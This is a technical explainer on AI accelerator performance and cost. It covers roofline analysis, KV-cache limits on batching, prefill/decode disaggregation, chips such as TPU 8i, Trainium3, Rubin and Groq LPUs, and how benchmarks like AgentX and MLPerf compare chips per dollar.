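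On a graph of speed against I, the line rises until I = P / W, the chip's break-even point, and then runs flat. For the H100 at 16 bits, that point is 989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. A job with 100 operations per byte can run at no more than 335 trillion operations per second on an H100, about a third of the peak. Doubling the chip's bandwidth would make this job twice as fast, while doubling its peak would not speed it up. Engineers call jobs below the break-even point memory-bound and jobs above it compute-bound.

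Each arithmetic unit on a chip has its own break-even point. How To Scale Your Model gives about 240 operations per byte for a TPU's matrix unit, but only about 3 for the TPU v5p's much slower vector unit. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, performs half an operation per byte, so it is memory-bound even on the vector unit.

### Training, prefill and decode

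The multiplication from the previous section, with 8,192 tokens and an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix, takes 1.1 trillion operations. At 16 bits per number, the tokens, the weights and the result each take up 134 megabytes. If each moves between memory and processor only once, the chip performs about 2,700 operations per byte moved, nine times the H100's break-even point. The arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds, while moving the data takes 0.12 milliseconds.

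Training is usually compute-bound because each step passes a batch of text, which may contain millions of tokens, through the same weights. The backward pass consists of similarly large matrix multiplications. Prefill is compute-bound for the same reason, except when inputs are short.

During decode, a single user supplies only one token at a time. The chip must still fetch all 134 megabytes of weights, but performs only 134 million operations on them, or one per byte. Fetching the weights takes 40 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.14, so the H100 runs at about 0.3% of its peak.

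With 16-bit weights, the number of operations per byte is roughly the number of tokens that share each weight, because each token needs two operations per weight and each weight occupies two bytes. With 8-bit weights, the ratio is twice the number of tokens, but the H100's peak arithmetic rate also doubles, so the chip still needs about 295 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy. If the software stores the weights in 4 bits and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, about 74 tokens are enough. Shorter formats can therefore speed up decode even on chips that cannot do arithmetic in them.

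The table applies the same sums to several current chips, using the dense rates from the previous section.

| Chip | Format | Break-even point (operations per byte) | Tokens that must share each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 295 | 295 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4-bit | 1,823 | 456 |
| Google TPU 8t | 4-bit | 1,930 | 483 |
| Google TPU 8i | 4-bit | 1,174 | 294 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 8-bit | 514 | 257 |
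| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 8-bit | 8 | 4 |

### Batching and the key-value cache

A server can process more tokens per weight it reads by batching, which means decoding for many users at once. In each step, the chip reads each weight once and applies it to one token from every user. A step for ten users therefore takes barely longer than a step for one.

The main obstacle to very large batches is the key-value cache. When a model produces a token, its attention step compares that token with every earlier one in the conversation. This requires two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. The chip keeps these lists in memory because recalculating them at every step would waste a lot of computation. The cache grows with every token, and each user has a separate one.

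Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers, according to *Part 8 of How To Scale Your Model*. One token therefore adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers to the cache, or 164 kilobytes at one byte each. A conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes, and one of 100,000 tokens 16.4 gigabytes.

Batching saves no time on reading these caches, because the chip uses each one for a single user. *Nvidia Inference* (2026), a technical overview, notes that batching barely improves GPU utilisation in attention during decode for this reason. In Llama 3 70B, attention performs 16 operations per byte of cache, however many users the chip serves.

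Google's TPU 8t and TPU 8i show the effect of changing the balance between arithmetic and memory. The 8t has 25% more peak arithmetic, while the 8i has 32% more memory bandwidth and a third more memory. The table gives upper limits for one chip of each kind running Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3 70B but accepts longer inputs. The 4-bit weights take up 35 gigabytes, and the cache uses one byte per number.

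| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 90,000 tokens/s | 72,000 tokens/s |
| Decode, one user with a short prompt | 187 tokens/s | 246 tokens/s |
| Decode, memory full of 8,000-token conversations | 138 users, 4,170 tokens/s in total | 193 users, 5,770 tokens/s in total |
| Decode, memory full of 100,000-token conversations | 11 users, 330 tokens/s in total | 15 users, 460 tokens/s in total |

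The prefill figure is the chip's peak divided by 140 billion operations per token, two for each weight. (Attention would add about 7% for an 8,000-token prompt.) The figure for one user is the bandwidth divided by 35 gigabytes. In the last two rows, the chip must read its whole memory for every step. This takes about 33 milliseconds on either TPU, so each user gets about 30 tokens per second. With 8,000-token conversations, the arithmetic takes only about 2 of those milliseconds on the 8t and 3 on the 8i.

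More memory would make room for more users, but the job would still not be compute-bound. With 8,000-token conversations, the intensity cannot exceed about 120 operations per byte, however many users there are. That is a tenth of the 8i's break-even point, so the 8t's extra arithmetic capacity would not help.

The operator also has to choose between speed for each user and total output. An 8i serving one user could generate 246 tokens per second, but that is about 4% of the total it could deliver to 193 users. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) report a similar trade-off on real GPUs, where raising each user's speed about tenfold cut total output about thirtyfold.

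Real speeds are well below these limits, particularly with few users. GLM-5, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has to read about 21 gigabytes of 4-bit weights per token. Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, so the limit for one user is about 3,000 tokens per second. The best result SemiAnalysis had from conventional software by August 2026 was 256 tokens per second, on newer GPUs. SemiAnalysis blames fixed delays, such as starting and synchronising thousands of small programs, and says that GPU memory's response time has not improved even as bandwidth has multiplied. The roofline model leaves out such delays. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* fitted a similar model to 111 benchmark runs and found that it fit best with 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% figure also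 reflects time spent on traffic between GPUs, which the model did not treat separately.

### Mixture-of-experts models and long sessions

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, and each token passes through only about 42 billion of them. This makes it fast for a single user, because the chips don't have to read the other experts' weights from memory. But in a large batch, different tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights. Each token still needs no more arithmetic than before, so the chips need about 18 times as many tokens as with a dense model to do the same amount of arithmetic per byte read. For a system of Rubin GPUs, that means about 8,000 tokens at a time instead of 456.

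No single GPU has room for 8,000 users' caches, or for all the weights of such a model. Operators therefore spread the experts over a scale-up group and process the users of all its chips in one batch. In a rack of 72 Rubins, each GPU would need to hold the caches of only about 110 users. But tokens then travel between chips to their experts and back in every layer, and if the links are slow, the chips wait for data from each other instead of from memory.

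Too little memory can cause the same problem in a dense model. Sail Research examined Google's TPU v6e, which offers a lot of arithmetic for its price but has only 32 gigabytes of memory, barely enough for 16 billion 16-bit weights. Even Gemma 4 31B, a medium-sized model, must be split across several chips, and the v6e's slow links can then easily become the bottleneck.

AI agents make memory capacity even more important. An agent works in many steps, and the text from each step becomes part of the input to the next. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* describe 393 recorded sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens, so prefill accounts for nearly all the tokens. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic, but a server with enough cache storage can skip most of it, because most of each input repeats the previous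 request. SemiAnalysis calculates that a server with unlimited cache storage could reuse 99.2% of the typical input, leaving only about 1,100 new tokens to process.

The saving depends on keeping the cache while the agent runs a test or waits for a search result. If the server has discarded a 100,000-token cache for Llama 3.1 70B, a TPU 8t needs at least two seconds to recalculate it. About half of that time goes to attention, which takes more computation per token as the input gets longer. Fetching a saved copy of the 16.4-gigabyte cache over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network takes a third of a second. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia blog post (Koparkar, 2026), describes software that moves idle caches to the host computer's memory or to storage, and sends each new request to the GPUs that already hold its cache.

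Model designers can also shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. According to Epoch AI, this cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, compared with 164 for Llama. In exchange, attention takes about three times as much arithmetic during decode. A chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity and little memory therefore suits Kimi better than Llama.

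### Splitting prefill from decode

When one chip does both phases, its arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode and its memory bandwidth is mostly idle during prefill. With a technique called chunked prefill, operators can overlap the two phases by splitting a new user's prompt into pieces and processing them while decoding for existing users. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. Prefill needs about 1 millisecond of the rack's arithmetic per user. The 1,000 decode steps need 868 milliseconds to read the weights, regardless of how many users are in the batch, plus half a millisecond per user to read the caches. With 200 users, prefill takes 200 milliseconds and decode takes 968. If the two overlap perfectly, total output rises with the number of users up to about 870, where the job becomes compute-bound. With 25,000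 input tokens, it becomes compute-bound at 130 users, because each user needs much more prefill.

Speculative decoding also uses idle arithmetic capacity. A small model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass, reading its weights once for the whole group. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output at a given batch size but multiplies total output by only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

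Operators can also run the phases on separate chips instead of overlapping them, an approach engineers call disaggregation. The prefill chips process the prompt, send the finished cache over the network, and start on the next prompt while the decode chips write the answer. Long prompts then no longer delay answers already under way, and the operator can choose different hardware for each phase. The drawback is the transfer, which takes about 26 milliseconds for an 8,000-token Llama cache over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network.

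The operator also has to buy prefill and decode chips in the right ratio, which depends on the requests. By the limits in the table, one TPU 8t doing prefill could supply two TPU 8is doing decode if each request had 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. With 100,000 new input tokens, it could supply only one. With the same context almost entirely in the cache, as in the agent sessions, it could supply more than 20. SemiAnalysis argues that this favours GPUs, because an operator can move them between prefill and decode by changing the software, while the mix of specialised chips is fixed at purchase. Specialised chips would need a large advantage, or very steady demand, to make up for this inflexibility.

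### Chips for each phase

Nvidia uses the Groq technology to speed up decode. An LPX rack of 256 LPUs has about the same peak arithmetic speed as 18 Rubin GPUs at 8 bits (315,000 TFLOPS), but more than 100 times their memory bandwidth. The rack would be a poor way to buy arithmetic for prefill. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes two ways to combine LPX racks with Rubin GPUs. In the simpler one, the GPUs do the prefill and send the cache to the LPUs once per turn, and the LPUs do all the decoding. This requires enough LPUs to hold the model's weights. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill eight racks.

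The other arrangement also splits decode. The Rubins keep the caches and do the attention, which needs a lot of memory, and the LPUs hold the rest of the weights, including the experts. In every layer, each token's row of numbers travels from the Rubins to the LPUs and back. These rows are small, but any delay in the links is repeated in each layer. Nvidia lists speculative decoding with an external draft model as a third option, and reports that Gemma 4 31B reached a median of 3,431 tokens per second on LPX with a 100,000-token context. Nvidia says LPX was in full production by August 2026. Amazon is working on a similar combination of Trainium3 and Cerebras' WSE-3, according to daily.dev's *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*.

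Nvidia had first planned a specialised chip for prefill. In September 2025 it announced the Rubin CPX, which had 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, instead of HBM. *Rubin CPX*, a reference page on the chip, explains that Nvidia chose this memory because prefill is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. The chip's status is now unclear. At its March 2026 conference, Nvidia indicated that the CPX rack was on hold, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). ServeTheHome wrote that Nvidia was concentrating on LPUs but had never officially cancelled the CPX.

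Around the start of September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the Rubin CPX project with a new design, according to Li's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*. The new version would have 168 gigabytes of HBM, nearly the arithmetic throughput of an ordinary Rubin, and slower links. Kuo expected production in early 2027, with one CPX for every Rubin. But in November, HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed it cancelled the CPX. That short Hungarian news item does not mention the redesign, so Nvidia may have been referring only to the original chip. Until Nvidia announces a product, forecasts of computing capacity should not count on one.

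Google divides training and inference less sharply, because the TPU 8t and 8i are both complete chips with HBM and similar arithmetic. Part of the 8i's advantage is its 384 megabytes of SRAM, which Google says keeps a model's active working set entirely on the chip. For Llama 3.1 70B, that much SRAM would hold the cache for fewer than 2,500 tokens, with no room left for the weights. Google's claim is therefore plausible only for a model spread over many chips, such as a group of 1,024, which has 393 gigabytes of SRAM.

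### Reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then often improve it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, such as a maths or programming problem. A program or another model scores the attempts, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. The model writes the attempts through decode, as it does in inference, so a large part of this kind of training has the same bottlenecks as inference.

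Counting operations understates generation's share of chip time. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations if the developer trains on every token once. But if the chips reach 40% of their peak in the training step and 5% in generation, a plausible gap given how little arithmetic decode uses, generation takes 73% of their time. The share is higher if the developer discards some attempts and lower if it trains on the same attempts several times.

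The two parts don't need to run in the same scale-up group. The generating chips send small amounts of finished text and occasionally receive new weights. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, each update is 140 gigabytes, which takes about three seconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link. A developer can therefore generate the attempts on hardware bought for serving users, perhaps when demand is low.

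Google Cloud's product page *Tensor Processing Units* labels the TPU 8i "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". Gupta and Mugazambi recommend it for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. An inventory that counts every 8i as inference capacity would therefore miss its use in training new models.

### What "inference chip" means

Some inference chips are merely better balanced for inference, while others can do little else. The TPU 8i is of the first kind, and Google says that both it and the 8t can run various workloads. The 8i's peak speed for 4-bit arithmetic is 80% of the 8t's, so compute-bound training would take at least 25% longer on the same number of chips. A very large training run would slow down more, because the 8i forms groups of up to 1,024 chips instead of 9,600, and traffic between groups uses a slower network. The 8t can also do inference, and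 its limit for serving Llama to a full batch of users with 8,000-token conversations is 72% of the 8i's. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with fast memory and reduced arithmetic speed, is also better suited to decode than to training but can do both.

Training on Groq's LPUs would be far less practical. A 70-billion-weight model takes up 560 gigabytes in training, which would fit on two Rubin GPUs but would fill 1,120 LPUs, or more than four racks, even without any token data. OpenAI's Jalapeno and the Taalas chip cannot train models.

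Product names are a poor guide to what a chip can do. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips to serve Claude as well as to train it. Google offers the TPU 8tx mainly for confidential inference and secondarily for small-scale training, even though its name shares a "t" with the training chip.

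## What the chips cost and what they deliver

Buyers choose between chips mainly on how much work they get per dollar, which depends on which of four costs they count. Production cost covers the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. The purchase price adds the seller's margin. Total cost of ownership adds the server, network, power and building over the chip's life, and analysts usually state it per chip-hour. The rental price is what a cloud company charges for an hour of use. It includes the company's profit and can rise when chips are scarce.

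### Production cost and margin

Google's TPU v7 (Ironwood) costs $4,600–5,500 to make, and Nvidia's B200, the GPU in the GB200, costs $5,700–7,300, according to estimates by Epoch AI. The two have similar 8-bit speeds. Their prices are much further apart because the sellers' gross margins differ. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production cost, so:

price = production cost / (1 − margin)

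Nvidia's margin on GPUs is about 75%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $4,000. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture. Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC, and sells them to Google. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's median estimate of what Google pays for a TPU v7 is $12,000. At Nvidia's margin, the price would be about $20,000.

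The two prices also cover different things. Nvidia's margin pays for designing the GPU and writing CUDA, while Google pays its own chip designers and compiler engineers separately. An outside customer also pays Google's margin, and the price of buying a TPU differs from the price of renting one. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, buying about 400,000 outright and renting the rest through Google's cloud.

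Amazon pays even less per chip. It owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and its outside design partners earn less than Broadcom does. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

The table shows Epoch AI's price estimates, divided by each chip's dense 8-bit peak.

| Chip | Estimated price | Who pays it | 8-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Dollars per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2025) | $22,000–30,000 | Nvidia's customers | 1,979 | 11–15 |
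| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | Nvidia's customers | 5,000 | 6.6–8.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | Nvidia's customers | 5,000 | 7.6–9.8 |
| AMD MI355X | $25,000–30,000 | AMD's customers | 5,033 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Google TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Google | 4,614 | 2.1–3.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | Amazon | about 1,300 | about 3 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 (2025) | about $8,500 | Chinese customers | 512 (whole numbers) | about 17 |

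A GB200 costs its buyer nearly three times as much per TFLOPS as a TPU v7 costs Google, although the B200 GPU in it costs only about a fifth more per TFLOPS to make than the TPU v7. Most of the difference is margin, but the GB200 price also includes a share of the Nvidia CPU that comes with every two GPUs. The GB300 looks like a worse buy than the GB200 because it costs more and has the same 8-bit speed. The extra money pays largely for about 100 gigabytes of additional memory per GPU, which price per TFLOPS doesn't reflect.

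Price per TFLOPS can be misleading, as Nvidia's H20 shows. Chinese buyers paid about $12,000 for one in 2024, although export rules had limited it to 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits. That is $41 per TFLOPS, nearly three times the H100's price per TFLOPS that year. The buyers had few alternatives, and the H20's fast memory made it useful for decode.

The H100 figure is the best supported of these estimates, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The Siyuan figure comes from revenue and unit sales in Cambricon's annual report. For the TPU, Epoch AI added up the likely costs of silicon, memory and packaging, then applied its estimate of Broadcom's margin. One research firm puts the TPU v7 at $8,000, while other reports put it at $12,000 or $13,000. AMD's older MI300X sold for $10,000–15,000, and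 Microsoft reportedly paid about $10,000.

Prices also change while the hardware stays the same. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the price of an H100-generation chip fell from $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. The average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 rose 26% in yuan between 2024 and 2025, after the United States blocked the H20 and Cambricon found buyers besides ByteDance, its main customer in 2024.

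### The cost of ownership

SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300 costs a very large cloud company $2.31 per hour to own. The GPU itself accounts for less than half of this, since a price of $43,000 spread over five years comes to about $1 an hour. The rest is the cost of the server, network, power and building.

The next table uses SemiAnalysis' hourly costs. The cost for Rubin comes from SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*, and the rest come from *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). The other columns divide each chip's peak figures by its hourly cost.

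| Chip | Cost per chip-hour | 16-bit TFLOPS per dollar | 8-bit TFLOPS per dollar | 4-bit TFLOPS per dollar | Memory bandwidth per dollar (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | $3.61 | 1,110 | 4,850 | 9,700 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 | 1,080 | 2,160 | 6,490 | 3.5 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 | 1,680 | 3,360 | 6,710 | 5.3 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | $1.05 | 640 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4.7 |

Rubin offers more than twice the GB300's 8-bit speed per dollar, but only about 2% more at 16 bits. Trainium3 is last by a wide margin at 4 bits and slightly ahead of the GB300 at 8 bits. AMD's chip leads at 16 bits and matches Rubin on memory bandwidth. Peak figures don't show which of these columns matters for a given job, so buyers need measurements.

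### InferenceX

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that serves public models on many kinds of chip and divides the output by the cost of ownership. Total output falls as the speed for each user rises, so the result is a curve. SemiAnalysis compares chips at the same "interactivity", its term for tokens per second per user.

SemiAnalysis published its first TPU v7 results in September 2026. The test ran an 8-bit version of Qwen3.5 397B, a large open model from Alibaba, and used the same chips for both prefill and decode. Under these conditions, the TPU delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. SemiAnalysis examined both Google's own costs and the higher costs of an outside customer.

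Using the same number format on both chips makes the test fair in one respect, but it favours the TPU, because Ironwood has no 4-bit arithmetic, while the B300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Google had also chosen Qwen3.5 as the first model to optimise for its new software. The 50% figure is the best point on the curve and reflects a well-tuned model, so a customer running another model might see less.

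### AgentX

AI agents send much longer inputs than the fixed-length prompts in older benchmarks, so SemiAnalysis added AgentX to InferenceX in August 2026. AgentX replays the 393 coding sessions described in the previous section. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that software recorded Claude Code sessions from users who had agreed to it. SemiAnalysis then removed the prompts and code but kept the length and timing of each request, the parts that repeated earlier requests, and the points where an agent started helper agents, which happened in 44% of sessions. The test replaces the removed text with synthetic text of the same length. After a warm-up, SemiAnalysis measures each set-up with several different numbers of simultaneous agents, for one hour each.

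Synthetic text can distort tests of speculative decoding, because a small model may guess meaningless text unusually well or badly. SemiAnalysis therefore sets the share of guesses that succeed to a rate measured in a separate test of each model. The replay can't measure the quality of the answers, so accuracy needs its own check. Faster systems also complete more requests in the hour, so they may process a slightly different mix of work.

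*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the benchmark runs on more than 1,000 chips. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD helped build it, and developers have made more than 70 changes to widely used serving software with AgentX as their target. SemiAnalysis expects most of these changes to speed up real services too. But vendors can tune their systems for a test they know in advance, and the results probably overstate the performance of systems from the vendors that put the most work into it.

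*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, November 2026) reports TPU v7 results for four models. With GLM-5.2 in 8-bit format, the TPU delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as the B200, B300 and MI355X. Nvidia's chips still did better in 4-bit format, which loses some accuracy. With Kimi K3, a large open model from Moonshot, the TPU was competitive with the GB300 and delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the other GPUs in the comparison. Inferact, which develops the serving program vLLM, submitted the Kimi result to SemiAnalysis, and RadixArk, which develops the rival program SGLang, submitted one for an open model from Meta.

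Nvidia responded to the TPU's Qwen3.5 result by assigning engineers and AI agents to its own entry. For an outside customer, its first new submission, with the GB300 in 4-bit format, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPU in 8-bit format across most of the curve. Elsewhere in the same article, Shan and colleagues describe the two as at parity, so the size of the TPU's lead is unclear.

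OpenAI's Jalapeno is also on InferenceX. Constantin reports that it beat the GB300 on power and speed, but without an ownership cost for Jalapeno, we can't tell whether its tokens are cheaper.

### Trainium3 against the GB300

Amazon submitted its first AgentX results, for GLM-5.2/5.3 in 4-bit format, on 25 November 2026. Faisal reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300. But EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives the lead as 4%, without explaining what that figure measures.

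SemiAnalysis' costs reconcile the two numbers. A GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour as a Trainium3 ($2.31 against $1.05). Dividing the advantage per dollar by 2.2 gives the output of one Trainium3 relative to one GB300:

| Tokens per second per user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
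| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The 4% is almost certainly Trainium3's lead per chip at the best point on the curve. At the other three points, a Trainium3 produced slightly less than a GB300. Nearly all of Trainium3's advantage per dollar therefore comes from its lower cost.

Even so, matching a GB300 is a strong result for Trainium3, which has a sixth of the GB300's 4-bit peak and about 60% of its memory bandwidth. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) attributes part of the result to the chip's design. In the paper's tests, Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth with small transfers, but Nvidia's GPUs could not. Amazon's software also spreads the model's experts over many chips. Another possible reason is that Nvidia's software for this model had room for improvement. Amazon's engineers helped check the paper's measurements of Trainium3.

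Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At the peak-performance setting, nine in ten requests received their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. SemiAnalysis calls the Trainium3 figures an "official preview" that may still change. On the same dashboard, Nvidia's own entry for its newest system, Vera Rubin, shows 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

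### MLPerf

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. In MLPerf Training, the score is the time a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Training times vary from run to run, so submitters repeat each test, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the remaining uncertainty at roughly 5% for most tests.

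Nvidia's Vera Rubin first appeared in the MLPerf Training v6.1 round in November 2026. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, Koparkar (2026) reports up to twice the GB300's performance per GPU. Rubin's peak speed is 1.6 times the GB300's at 16 bits, 2.3 times at 4 bits and 3.5 times at 8 bits, so anyone using 8-bit peaks would have expected a much larger gain. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Rubin costs 56% more per hour, so its best result is about 1.3 times the GB300's training performance per dollar.

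On one test based on the model DeepSeek-V3, quadrupling the number of Rubin GPUs from 256 to 1,024 cut the training time from 16 minutes to about four. This is nearly perfect scaling, but real training runs last for weeks and lose time to failures, as Beam's did. The largest entries, from Nvidia and Microsoft, each used 10,240 GPUs of the previous generation.

Nvidia says it won every test in the round, a claim that also covers its older systems. *A new Nvidia chip rack beat six of seven industry benchmarks* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin itself set records in six of the seven tests.

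Nvidia's sweep means less because every other chipmaker skipped at least one test. According to Koparkar, only Nvidia's platform had results on all of them. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1* (2026) reports that Google kept pace, but Koparkar lists Google Cloud among the companies that submitted results with Nvidia hardware, so Google's results may not have come from its TPUs. The 24 submitters in the previous training round included AMD and Google but not Amazon, Huawei or Cerebras, according to *CORRECTION*, a reissued MLCommons press release. Google's Ironwood and Cerebras' chips were also missing from the April 2026 round of MLPerf Inference, the consortium's older benchmark for running models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

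In that April round, AMD submitted results for systems with eight MI355X GPUs. By AMD's account, they reached 92–104% of the B300's speed on Llama 2 70B and 82–91% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Based on SemiAnalysis's ownership cost of $2.26 per hour for the B300, AMD's chip delivered roughly 25–55% more work per dollar on these tests. But AMD submitted nothing for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model on which Nvidia reported its strongest results. By September, AMD had submitted DeepSeek-R1 results and taken first place with 512 GPUs, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 GPUs, so AMD's win does not show that its individual chips are faster.

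### MLPerf Endpoints and Nvidia's tenfold claim

MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, published in November 2026, is a newer test of coding and office agents, which Nvidia had pushed for. Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin had delivered more than ten times as much output per kilowatt as the GB300 on Kimi K3. The footnotes to a technical post by NVIDIA (2026) contain the details:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
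| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Delay before the first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 101 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is 11-fold per kilowatt but 28-fold per GPU. A Rubin GPU has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300, 2.3 times its peak 4-bit performance, and the same amount of memory. Those differences are unlikely to produce a 28-fold gap unless software or settings also contributed. The GB300 system handled just one request per GPU at a time, so it was probably far from its most efficient configuration. The comparison also required at least 50 tokens per second per user, and a lower minimum would have let the GB300 serve more users at once.

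Nvidia ran both systems. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Vera Rubin result was provisional and unverified. On the three models Nvidia tested, the gain per kilowatt ranged from fivefold to tenfold. But in September's Inference round, a 72-GPU Vera Rubin system was 95% faster than the GB300. Rubin's measured advantage over its predecessor therefore ranges from about twofold to more than tenfold, depending on the job and the unit of measurement.

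### Software gains on the same chips

Nvidia's GB300 became 2.7 times as fast at serving DeepSeek-R1 in the six months before April 2026, with no change to the hardware. The cloud company Nebius, an Nvidia partner, submitted the faster result. According to The Decoder, the speedup came from combining small programs, separating prefill (processing the prompt) from decode (generating the response), spreading the model's experts over more GPUs, and producing several tokens at a time. The speedup on Llama 3.1 405B, an older dense model, was 1.5 times. By September, Nvidia had reported improvements of up to 1.6 times since April.

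The 2.7-fold gain from software cut the cost of each token by more than 60%, and it is larger than the best gain in training speed from the GB300 to Rubin. These software gains are the largest that Nvidia chose to highlight, and they date from when the software for these GPUs was new, so forecasters can't assume that gains will continue at the same rate.

Software can also reverse the ranking of two chips. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that with GLM 5.3 running on SGLang, Nvidia's GPUs were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's at 150 tokens per second per user. Even free AMD chips would not have closed the gap, because the buyer would still have to pay for servers, power and buildings. But a companion article reports that with AMD's own serving software, ATOM, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 per dollar at some speeds. In another comparison on the same model, the GB300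 produced 79% more tokens per chip, but SemiAnalysis calculated a cost advantage of only 16%, because the GB300 costs much more to own.

### Converting dollars into compute

By Epoch AI's central price estimates, $1 billion would buy about 23,000 GB300s, 83,000 TPU v7s at Google's price, or 118,000 Siyuan 590s. In peak 8-bit speed, the GB300s would equal roughly 59,000 H100s, the TPUs 194,000, and the Siyuans 30,000. A forecast of computing power based on spending could therefore be wrong by a factor of six if it assumes the wrong buyer and chip.

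The forecaster also has to know what the $1 billion covers. Apple, which buys far fewer AI chips than the largest cloud companies, reportedly paid $3.7–4 million for each GB300 rack, or $51,000–55,000 per GPU. At that price, $1 billion spent only on racks buys fewer than 20,000 GPUs, and the building to put them in costs extra.

A legal threshold in dollars would have the same problem. If a law applied to any training run that cost more than $100 million, and developers counted only the cost of owning the chips, a run just below the limit could use the following amounts of computation at 40% utilisation:

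| Chip | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |

A developer that rented its chips at twice the cost of owning them would reach the limit with half as much computation. Lawmakers would have to specify whether a company such as Google counts its own TPUs at cost or at the price it charges customers.

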